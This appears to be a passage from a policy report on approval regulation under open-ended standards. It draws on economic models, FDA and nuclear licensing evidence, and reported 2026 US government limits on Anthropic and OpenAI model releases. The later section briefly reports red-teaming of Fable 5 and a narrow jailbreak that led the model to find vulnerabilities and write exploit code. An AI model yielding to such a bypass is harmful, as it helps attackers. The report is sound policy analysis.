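The model also assumes that everything that helps a developer pass makes its AI system safer. Suppose instead that some spending, such as on longer reports and more tests of well-known dangers, doesn't reduce risk but impresses reviewers 1.5 times as much per dollar as real safety work. A developer that cared only about approval would spend money on nothing else. At σ = 20, it could spend 53 and appear to have made an effort of 80, without reducing the risk.

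Real developers would probably mix the two, since a reviewer is likely to notice if there is no safety work at all, and a tenth report on the same danger is less impressive than the first. But the tendency is the same one that *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) found in a model of government agencies. The agency can improve its regulations through effort, but an overseer can see only some of that effort and can only veto the result. Oversight can improve the regulations, although the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into what it can't.

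A developer seeking approval is in much the same position as the agency. Reviewers can count the developer's tests and read its documentation, but they may find it harder to judge whether its staff thought seriously about unfamiliar dangers. If the regulator's standard becomes vaguer and the developer responds by spending more, most of the increase may go to work that reviewers can easily see.

Developers may also choose tests that they expect to go well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant, the researcher, tried to win an evaluator's approval and could use private information to manipulate how a sample was selected. The researchers behaved as game theory predicted and always benefited from this ability. The evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the predictions, so reviewers may not correct for selective evidence as a perfectly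 rational person would. For AI developers, the equivalent would be choosing which prompts, languages or versions of a model to test.

### What a regulator can learn from the timing of an application

A developer also decides when to stop testing, and its choice may reveal what it privately thinks of its product. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that initially knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results are public. Before each test, it can instead apply for approval or withdraw, and after the second it must do one or the other. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does.

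Suppose the regulator will accept a product only if its expected success rate is at least 41%. The firm's private estimate, which carries as much weight as ten earlier trials, is 40% if the product is strong and 30% if it is weak. These numbers are invented to fit Carpenter and Ting's conditions. A successful test raises the estimates to 45% and 36%, so a strong product meets the standard. A weak one needs a second success, which raises its estimate to 42%. But the regulator sees only the successful test, which looks the same for both products.

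The firms with the best private information and early results tend to apply first. The others either run more tests to improve their record or withdraw, though some with weak products also apply early, hoping to pass as strong. If most products are weak, the regulator can't reasonably approve every application that follows a single success. In one equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own), it refuses just enough of them that a firm with a weak product does as well by testing again as by applying early. The early applications then have an average quality of exactly 41%. Throughout the model, approval keeps out the worst products, but the regulator often can't distinguish products just below its bar from those above it.

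A long record of tests may be a sign of weakness here, although economists often treat costly effort as a sign of quality. The regulator's expectations also affect how long good products wait. If the regulator has little confidence in the products at first, there is an equilibrium in which it refuses every application that follows a single success. Even strong products must then go through another test they didn't need.

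It's unclear whether AI developers would sort themselves this way. In the model, the firm's profit rises with the quality of its product, so a firm with a better product has more to gain from applying. That assumption seems reasonable for a drug's effectiveness. But a small chance that criminals could misuse an AI model may hardly affect its sales, in which case developers of safe and dangerous models would be equally eager to apply early.

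Carpenter and Ting predict that the effect of firm size on mistaken approvals depends on how long the firm tests. After short testing, they expect more mistaken approvals for firms that can test cheaply, which are usually the larger ones. When testing is expensive, the regulator suspects that an early applicant is trying to avoid the cost, so it refuses more often and makes fewer mistaken approvals. After long testing, they expect more mistaken approvals for firms whose tests are expensive. A firm that kept paying for such tests seems to believe in its product, so the regulator is more willing to approve it, even when the product is bad.

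They tested this on drugs that the FDA had approved. For one set of 196 drugs, they measured error by the length of later safety changes to each label. For another set of 1,071 drugs, one measure of error was withdrawal from a foreign market. In both sets, more experience went with fewer errors among large firms' drugs with long development times, as they had predicted. For short development times, the only statistically significant support came from a group of 18 drugs, so the predictions about short testing are less well supported. Because the data cover only approved drugs, they can't show how often the regulator wrongly refused one.

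### Regulators that can keep asking for more

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, focus on who can make a binding promise. In their model, evidence about a product accumulates gradually and both sides see all of it, so the firm has no private information. The firm pays for the research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator benefits from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If the harm from a bad approval is four times the benefit from a good one, for example, the regulator breaks even by approving when it is 80% confident that the product is good.

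Suppose first that the firm can apply only once and the regulator must approve or reject. The firm does research until confidence reaches 80%, which is just enough for the regulator to approve, and then applies, because more evidence could only hurt its chances. If early results are poor enough, the firm abandons the product, because reaching 80% would probably cost more than it's worth.

Now suppose the regulator can ask for more evidence. At 80%, it expects to gain nothing from approving, so it loses nothing by waiting, and further research at the firm's expense might expose a bad product. It therefore holds out for more than 80%. The firm anticipates this and gives up sooner when results are disappointing. The regulator ends up with more evidence about promising products and less about doubtful ones, some of which would have turned out to be good. Henry and Ottaviani cite a laboratory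 experiment by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012) as evidence that people respond to demands for more information in this way.

The regulator would do better if it could commit to a standard in advance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it would normally hold out for 90% but commits to approving at 87%. It loses very little when a product reaches 87%, because a small change near its preferred level hardly matters. In return, the firm is willing to keep researching through worse results, which the regulator values because it doesn't pay for the research. Henry and Ottaviani show that this kind of commitment makes both sides better off than no commitment.

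But the regulator will want to break the promise. When confidence reaches 87%, the firm has already paid for the research, and the regulator would again prefer to see a little more evidence. A standard such as "acceptable risk" doesn't prevent this, since the regulator can always say that the risk isn't acceptable yet. A developer that expects this will invest less in doubtful models, even if the regulator is competent and means well.

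Henry and Ottaviani compare these cases with the history of American drug regulation. They liken the 1938 Act to the case without commitment, because it let the FDA ask for more evidence than companies had volunteered. The 1962 amendments strengthened the agency and gave it authority to set standards for each stage of testing. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that this authority also made commitment possible, because the agency could use it to limit its later demands.

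A regulator can commit to a standard that changes with the evidence instead of a fixed one. Henry and Ottaviani describe work by McClellan (2017) in which the regulator starts with a fairly high bar and lowers it if the evidence gets bad enough, but never below the point at which the regulator breaks even. The lower bar keeps the firm from giving up. This policy would be hard to defend in public, because the regulator would be relaxing its requirements for the products that had done badly in tests.

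Commitment isn't always best for society in this model, because a regulator that cares only about the product's users ignores the firm's costs and profits. If research is free and delay doesn't matter, commitment leads to perfect decisions. If research is expensive enough, society does better when the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application, since the firm then abandons fewer good products. Frontier testing is costly and AI models become outdated quickly, which might favour the single application, but the comparison requires knowing how much harm a bad approval would do. It also treats that harm as an ordinary loss to be weighed against the benefits, whereas somebody who thinks a bad approval could lead to a catastrophe would put much more weight on avoiding mistaken approvals.

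### Later releases and rivals

A regulator may also raise its bar from one model to the next after seeing what developers can do. Suppose every unit of effort above 50 raises the average bar for the developer's next model by half a unit. In the approval model, a developer that makes a serious attempt matches any increase in the average bar one for one, so each extra unit of effort now means another half unit later. The developer therefore holds back to keep the next bar lower, even though this makes refusal more likely. At σ = 20, its best effort falls from about 74 to 65, and its chance of approval falls from 88% to 77%.

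A developer that expects to seek approval for later releases also has more reason to cooperate than one that expects to apply only once. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. A good reputation can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait. In the model, expecting later releases makes *D* larger, because a bad impression now could harm several of them.

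Competition affects both *D* and *c*. If a refusal would let a rival take the developer's customers, *D* rises. At σ = 35, doubling *D* to 200 changes the developer's choice from giving up to an effort of about 95. But if each month of testing also gives rivals time to catch up, *c* rises too. At σ = 20, raising *c* from 1 to 1.5 makes the developer give up. If *c* and *D* both double, its choice doesn't change. We therefore can't predict whether competition will make developers more careful without knowing whether they lose more from being refused or from taking longer to apply.

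One developer's effort can also raise the bar for others. At σ = 20, a large company whose release is worth 200 would choose an effort of about 83 if it ignored the effect on later reviews. If the regulator applies the same half-unit increase to everyone, the average bar for the next round rises from 50 to about 67. A smaller company whose release is worth 100 will then give up, although it would have made a serious attempt at the old bar. The large company also faces the higher bar, but it may welcome the change if it benefits enough from having one fewer competitor.

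## What drug, device and nuclear approval show

Economic models can suggest how an uncertain approval standard changes a developer's choices, but not by how much. US regulators have judged drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors against broad criteria for decades, and their records give some idea of how large the effects are.

### The first device of its kind

Since 1976, a company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the United States, such as a pacemaker or a replacement heart valve, has needed the FDA's approval, which requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The regulations accept many kinds of evidence, including partially controlled studies and trials without a matched control group. In *Providing Value to New Health Technology*, an official at a device regulator says that nobody has written down whether a given type of device needs a trial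 of 200 patients or 500.

A company can therefore misjudge the requirement badly. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

The economist Ariel Dora Stern measured how common such delays are in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), using the review times of 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. A longer version appears in her doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014). The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories called product codes, and her data contain 249 of them. One code covers drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine.

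Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first. She adjusted for the company, its experience with the FDA, the medical specialty, the year and whether the device qualified for faster review. The first device spent 34% longer under review than the second, a difference of about 7.2 months. Third and fourth devices were reviewed no faster than second ones, so nearly all of the extra delay fell on the first.

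On average, the pioneer then had 3.8 years on the market before the FDA approved a competitor, so the delay equaled about 16% of its lead. Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs at least $6.7 million per device, or 7% of the cost of bringing one to market.

Reviewers' need for time to understand new technology does not seem to explain the delays. Stern tested this explanation on heart devices, because the FDA sometimes creates a new product code for a changed design that does a familiar job. It approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, for example, and from 1997 it gave some redesigned defibrillators their own codes. If unfamiliar technology caused the delays, the first device in a later code should have had a shorter delay. But the first device in a code still took about 5.3 months longer after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved similar technology,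 and she found no additional delay for devices that were technologically new.

The second result is much less certain than the first. It comes from 183 devices in only eight groups, and the margin of error runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower. A sample of this size could miss a substantial effect of novelty.

### What changed when the FDA published guidelines

Stern's preferred explanation is that neither side knows what an application in a new category should contain. To test it, she looked at four guidance documents that the FDA published between 2008 and 2010, covering nine product codes for heart devices. The FDA had received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002, but it didn't publish its criteria for them until 2008, after approving four. Average review times fell in all four groups:

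| Type of device | Months before guidance | Months after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 |

These are raw averages. Stern also matched each device with two similar ones for which the FDA published no guidance, and estimated that guidance shortened review by 6.1 months, or 41%.

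This figure is rough, partly because only 15 of the 64 devices in the raw comparison came after the guidance. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and it may have chosen those it already understood well, whose reviews might have become faster anyway. Stern left applications submitted after 2007 out of her main sample because the slowest might still have been awaiting a decision and so be missing from the data. She couldn't do this when studying guidance published in 2008 or later, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Still, reviews became faster in every group, and the matched estimate is large enough that guidance probably helped.

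The study measures only review times, so it can't show whether pioneers also ran more trials than the FDA would have required. It also leaves out devices that companies abandoned before applying. Stern found that small private companies without a larger owner made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of later entrants, depending on the definition. We would expect such a gap if small companies couldn't afford the delay, but the statistical evidence for the gap is weak.

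Most other evidence about abandoned projects comes from the companies themselves. Drug company staff interviewed for *Stuck in translation* said unclear regulation slowed digital health projects that would probably have benefited society. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU's current device rules reduce innovation also rested largely on self-reports until 2026. Companies have an interest in blaming the regulator, so Stern's administrative records are better evidence than their complaints.

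A frontier developer is in a similar position to Stern's pioneers. Its regulator has few past decisions to go by and may not have published guidance on what an application should contain. The developer has to work this out at its own expense, and its competitors can then copy the answer. The comparison is closest for a model with a new kind of capability, and weaker for a slightly improved version of a model the regulator has already reviewed. But in Stern's data, reviews took longer for devices with a new code, even when the technology was familiar. If an AI regulator treated every release as a new category, developers could be in the pioneer's position with each release.

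### How "safe and effective" gained a meaning

The FDA also requires drugs to be safe and effective, but the first drug for a disease tends to be reviewed slightly faster. Among the 693 drugs Stern studied, reviews were about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. The first drug in a group took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs. The first devices took longer than average, at 21.5 months compared with 18.1 months for all devices.

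Stern's explanation is that drugs are much more alike than devices. Patients swallow, inject, inhale or apply nearly all of them, so the FDA can expect roughly the same series of trials for each. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and is mainly a test for side effects. Phase II tests whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred people, and Phase III confirms the results in as many as 3,000. The company discusses its plans with the FDA before these trials begin, and its later application follows a set structure that covers even the solvents used to make the active ingredient.

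In the 1970s the FDA also began issuing guidelines for clinical trials, which were less formal than regulations but described the kind of experiment it expected. The FDA can still ask for more, so the criterion remains open-ended, but drug companies have a much better idea of what approval requires.

The FDA's concern for its reputation affects how cautiously it applies the criterion. Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of drug approval Stern builds on, treats the agency as wanting to protect both patients and its own standing. Approving a drug that later injures people damages that standing, while waiting lets the agency learn more. But waiting can also damage its standing if patients are organised. Studies that Stern cites found that the FDA responds to groups representing people with diseases such as cancer and AIDS. Pressure from these groups gives it more reason to hurry the first treatment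 for a disease than the tenth.

### Delayed treatments and harmful approvals

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, opposes requiring approval for AI models. It argues that the FDA is too cautious because the public blames it for harmful drugs but not for deaths that occur while useful drugs await approval. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The article says this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but it attributes the figure only to "experts". Any such estimate depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and on what the extra testing might have revealed.

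Approving a harmful product can also do great damage. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA's testing requirements hadn't prevented this, but a longer trial before approval might have.

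Examples like these don't show whether the bar is too high or too low on average. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to answer that question for medical devices by comparing the United States with the EU, which required less testing. More testing delays devices and makes them more expensive to introduce, but it helps buyers avoid bad ones. Using their model, they couldn't distinguish the US level of testing from the level that would do the most good overall, but they found that the EU could have gained from more. This is evidence against the idea that the FDA's incentives must lead to far too much testing. The result depends on the model's assumptions, however, and predates the EU's current device rules.

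Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied devices for which the FDA relaxed its requirements. Companies, especially smaller and less experienced ones, introduced more and better products. Severe adverse events didn't increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Both sets of findings could be right, since a regulator's requirements can be roughly right overall but too strict for some products. Rogers suggests that standards and liability partly replaced review before sale. Frontier AI is not a mature technology, and it's unclear how courts will assign liability for much of the harm it could cause, so his results offer less support for relaxing review of AI models.

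### Adequate protection and reasonable reductions

US nuclear regulation uses two open-ended standards that work differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, a threshold that no single number defines. "As low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) applies to radiation doses. Plants must keep doses below numerical limits, and ALARA requires operators to reduce them further where they reasonably can.

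As Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, the case for keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose may cause cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Suppose new shielding costs $1 million per plant and, according to this model, would prevent one death if 50 plants installed it. Preventing that death would cost $50 million, but ALARA doesn't specify whether that is too much. If an operator installs the shielding, an inspector can then ask whether another layer is also reasonably achievable.

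Critics therefore object that the requirement can keep rising without limit. The word "reasonably" should set a limit, because each further reduction tends to cost more and prevent less harm, but somebody has to decide where that limit is. Critics also point out that the doses can be lower than the natural background radiation in some parts of the world, and that scientists disagree about whether such doses do any harm.

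In 1994, a consulting firm concluded that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors had asked for more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for resisting the NRC's requests. Nuclear utilities paid for the study, although the NRC's inspector general supported some of its findings. But in 1997, government auditors complained that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants. An agency with wide discretion can be too strict with some companies and too lenient with others.

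It is harder to show that ALARA made reactors expensive. Longstreth and colleagues list many other causes of the delays and cost overruns that began in the 1970s, including slower growth in electricity demand, higher wages and financing problems. The average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, two years before regulators adopted ALARA. Over roughly the same period, the regulator's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half.

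A more recent project had trouble because its approval was too rigid. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first under a licence that covers both construction and operation. Congress and the NRC wanted to keep builders from finishing a plant and only then learning that it needed changes. But the design was new, and during construction the builders found 180 small changes they had to make, each of which required a licence amendment. Approving everything in advance protected the builders from later changes in what the NRC wanted, but made it harder for them to change the design themselves.

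### The NuScale application

NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small modular reactor, a type the NRC had never certified. The staff finished its safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. According to Fortune (2023), it was the seventh reactor design cleared for use in the United States, and the other six were traditional large reactors.

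World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports NuScale's claim that it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the information for its application. The application was more than 12,000 pages long, and NuScale gave the NRC over two million pages of supporting material. NuScale expected to pay the NRC far less than it spent on preparation, between $55 million and $65 million for the review plus $12 million for discussions beforehand, according to the nuclear industry's trade association (NEI, 2018). This fits Carpenter and Ezell's prediction that most of the cost of approval comes from producing evidence, although NuScale would have needed to do some of the engineering anyway.

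NEI complained that NRC staff sometimes asked for more information than adequate protection required. The NRC gave a different account in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). It tracked 29 especially difficult issues and said some arose because NuScale applied before finishing its design. The company was still testing valves in the emergency cooling system, and the results led to many design changes and new analyses during the review. Both accounts may be partly true. To find out how much of NuScale's work was over-compliance, we would need to know which of the two million pages the reviewers relied on.

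The company's next application went more smoothly, and the NRC approved the follow-on design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. But approval didn't guarantee a sale. NuScale and its first customer, a Utah-based group of utilities, had already cancelled their planned plant in November 2023 as its expected cost rose.

### Reforms that replace one open phrase with another

In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate in an "efficient" manner that doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, told the NRC to revise all its regulations and guidance within 18 months, set deadlines for licensing decisions and reconsider the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC responded with more than 25 rulemakings. In March 2026 it completed a new licensing route for advanced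 reactors, and in July it proposed replacing ALARA with a graded approach to doses below the legal limits, while keeping the linear no-threshold model.

NRC reviews have become faster. The agency finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a company building an advanced reactor in Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Longstreth and colleagues welcome much of this but warn against overcorrection. Investors in a plant need many years to recover their money, so a lenient rule is of little use to them if the next administration may reverse it. Longstreth and colleagues also warn that a short deadline doesn't speed up an agency with too few staff, because the agency may delay the start of the review period.

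In *Nuclear power's new rule book*, Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) worry about the word "efficient". In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws, so judges will now decide what the word means. Joslin and colleagues expect them to require a cost-benefit analysis. That could put even the NRC's ordinary safety margins in doubt, because regulators add them deliberately in case their estimates are wrong. A company could also get a licence under the NRC's interpretation and then lose it in court. In the approval model, the reforms have probably lowered the average bar, μ, while making companies less sure where it will be in five years, which raises σ.

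### Paperwork written for judges

Environmental impact statements are a well-known example of defensive paperwork in the United States, although they usually protect the government agency. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and opponents can sue if they think the study left something out. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a statement of more than 3,600 pages about a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that strict court decisions had led agencies that feared lawsuits to prepare ever longer statements.

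This is a judge's observation, and he didn't measure how much of the length came from fear of lawsuits. The case also shows how hard it is to identify over-compliance, because the courts disagreed about whether the 3,600 pages were enough. A lower court found them inadequate because they said too little about oil drilling and refining elsewhere, and the Supreme Court reversed.

### Which findings carry over to AI

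Stern's result about guidance is probably the easiest to apply to AI, because companies that know what to submit can include it the first time, whatever they make. But the FDA published its guidance on drug-eluting stents six years after the first application, and an AI regulator that waited that long would be writing about models no longer in use. It could publish guidance earlier if it concentrated on the form of an application, such as which tests to report and how to document them. These requirements would go out of date more slowly than minimum scores.

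Delay also hurts AI developers more. *Out of Control* says AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a delay of 7.2 months, like the one Stern's pioneers faced, would use up about half to three-quarters of that time. But AI reviews needn't take as long as medical ones. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) looked at 27 devices that met an unmet medical need and found that the main trials lasted a median of three years. Researchers had to wait to see what happened to the patients, whereas many tests of an AI model take only days or weeks.

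Speed doesn't help if the tests can't detect the harm. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular side effect. We can then be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. If a developer ran a million test conversations with an AI model without any serious problem, we would learn much less about what could happen when a criminal spends weeks looking for a weakness, because the criminal deliberately behaves unlike the average user and might need to succeed only once.

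The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach fits specific uses of AI better than the general models underneath them. A hospital can test whether a program finds tumours in scans, but regulators may be unable to list a general model's possible harms in advance. The institute also credits the FDA with making companies produce much of what we know about drugs. An AI regulator could do the same, but it might build up knowledge more slowly. The "safe and effective" standard became more predictable because reviewers kept seeing similar trials of similar products, while a new AI model may have abilities that the last set of tests didn't cover.

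When NuScale redesigned valves during the review of its reactor, the change created extra work for both the company and the regulator. AI developers could face this problem more often, because a model is much easier to change than a reactor. If every change restarts the review, a developer may leave a known flaw in place to avoid the delay, but if changes need no further review, the regulator may approve a model that differs from the one it tested.

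Monitoring after release could make up for some of the weaknesses of testing, depending on how the developer releases the model. The developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't recall other people's copies, so there is a stronger case for caution before release.

Stern reports that the FDA rejects almost no applications for high-risk medical devices, but its requirements make companies wait months and may keep some from applying at all. An AI regulator could likewise refuse nobody and still have a large effect on what developers release and when, so its refusal rate alone would be a poor measure of its effect.

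## Direct government intervention in US model releases, April to July 2026

In mid-2026, no US statute required developers to get federal approval before releasing a frontier model. But on three occasions between April and July, federal officials limited who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials published no criteria for any of these decisions, so each company had to learn in private talks what would satisfy them.

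### The refusal to widen Project Glasswing

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic withheld it from the public and shared it with selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. It called this scheme Project Glasswing.

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos by late April, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more. On 29 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, an unnamed administration official told Bloomberg the same, and Anthropic declined to comment. The public account depends on anonymous sources.

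Officials reportedly objected on grounds of security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. New users would have competed for that capacity with the government agencies already using Mythos. The government's worry was reasonable for a customer, but it has little to do with whether the 70 organisations could use the model safely. The objections also left unclear whether Anthropic needed to screen its partners better or add computing capacity.

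In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the White House had any legal authority to stop the expansion, but says Anthropic honoured the refusal. The post also discusses an objection from the policy commentator Neil Chilson, who thought the refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal vetoes favour well-connected companies. Thezvi adds that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to admit important European firms, which the refusal kept out.

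Officials set no known deadline for reconsidering, and the case had no clear end. Anthropic was still discussing new Glasswing partners with the government on 30 June. Roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), but the government had not published how it chose them.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of tasks.

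Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Officials checked the findings with the NSA and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to press reports summarised in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a "bad decision".

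The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

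A law-firm article on Mondaq says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. Anthropic's account mentions no such period and says the order took effect immediately. In either case, the company had no time to build a system for checking nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But any user Anthropic left connected might have been a foreign national, so it disabled both models for everyone.

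The main dates are:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models.
- 26 June: Commerce lets Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stays under control.
- 30 June: Commerce lifts the requirement for both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.

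The legal restriction therefore lasted 18 days, as reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). De Mooy's figure of 19 days is also correct if we count until users regained access to Fable.

During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies for signs of misuse. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common industry standard.

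In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reported "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and the list of organisations at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not tell from these statements how resistant to jailbreaks its own model had to be.

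### How export controls could reach a hosted model

Fable ran on computers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. A user in Canada sent it a question and received an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. To call this an export, the Commerce Department had to make several legal claims, some of them new.

The Commerce Department first had to treat the model as a controlled item. The relevant law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any such item.

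The department could then use the doctrine of "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who gives secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence even though the designs never leave the country.

But the department also had to show that letting someone use a hosted model "releases" it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had advised companies that giving customers remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power under existing law.

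Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. On this view, access to a model might eventually give away much of what it can do. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat machine-readable software as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as technology if they helped somebody build a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

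Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits the worry that spies might use Fable for hacking, but it is a poor explanation for barring British civilians.

He imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department had regularly sent such letters to semiconductor companies about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review of the letter had taken place or was required (S&P Global, 2026).

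A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic did not sue over the directive, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion's complaint. A company that receives such a letter must therefore decide whether to obey the order long before a court is likely to rule on its legality.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

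OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to limit the launch. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials didn't publish a definition of this phrase or a test for it.

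The model's test results gave some reason for concern. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. That version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework.

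OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI put it more mildly in public, saying that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". About 20 companies had access at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each one.

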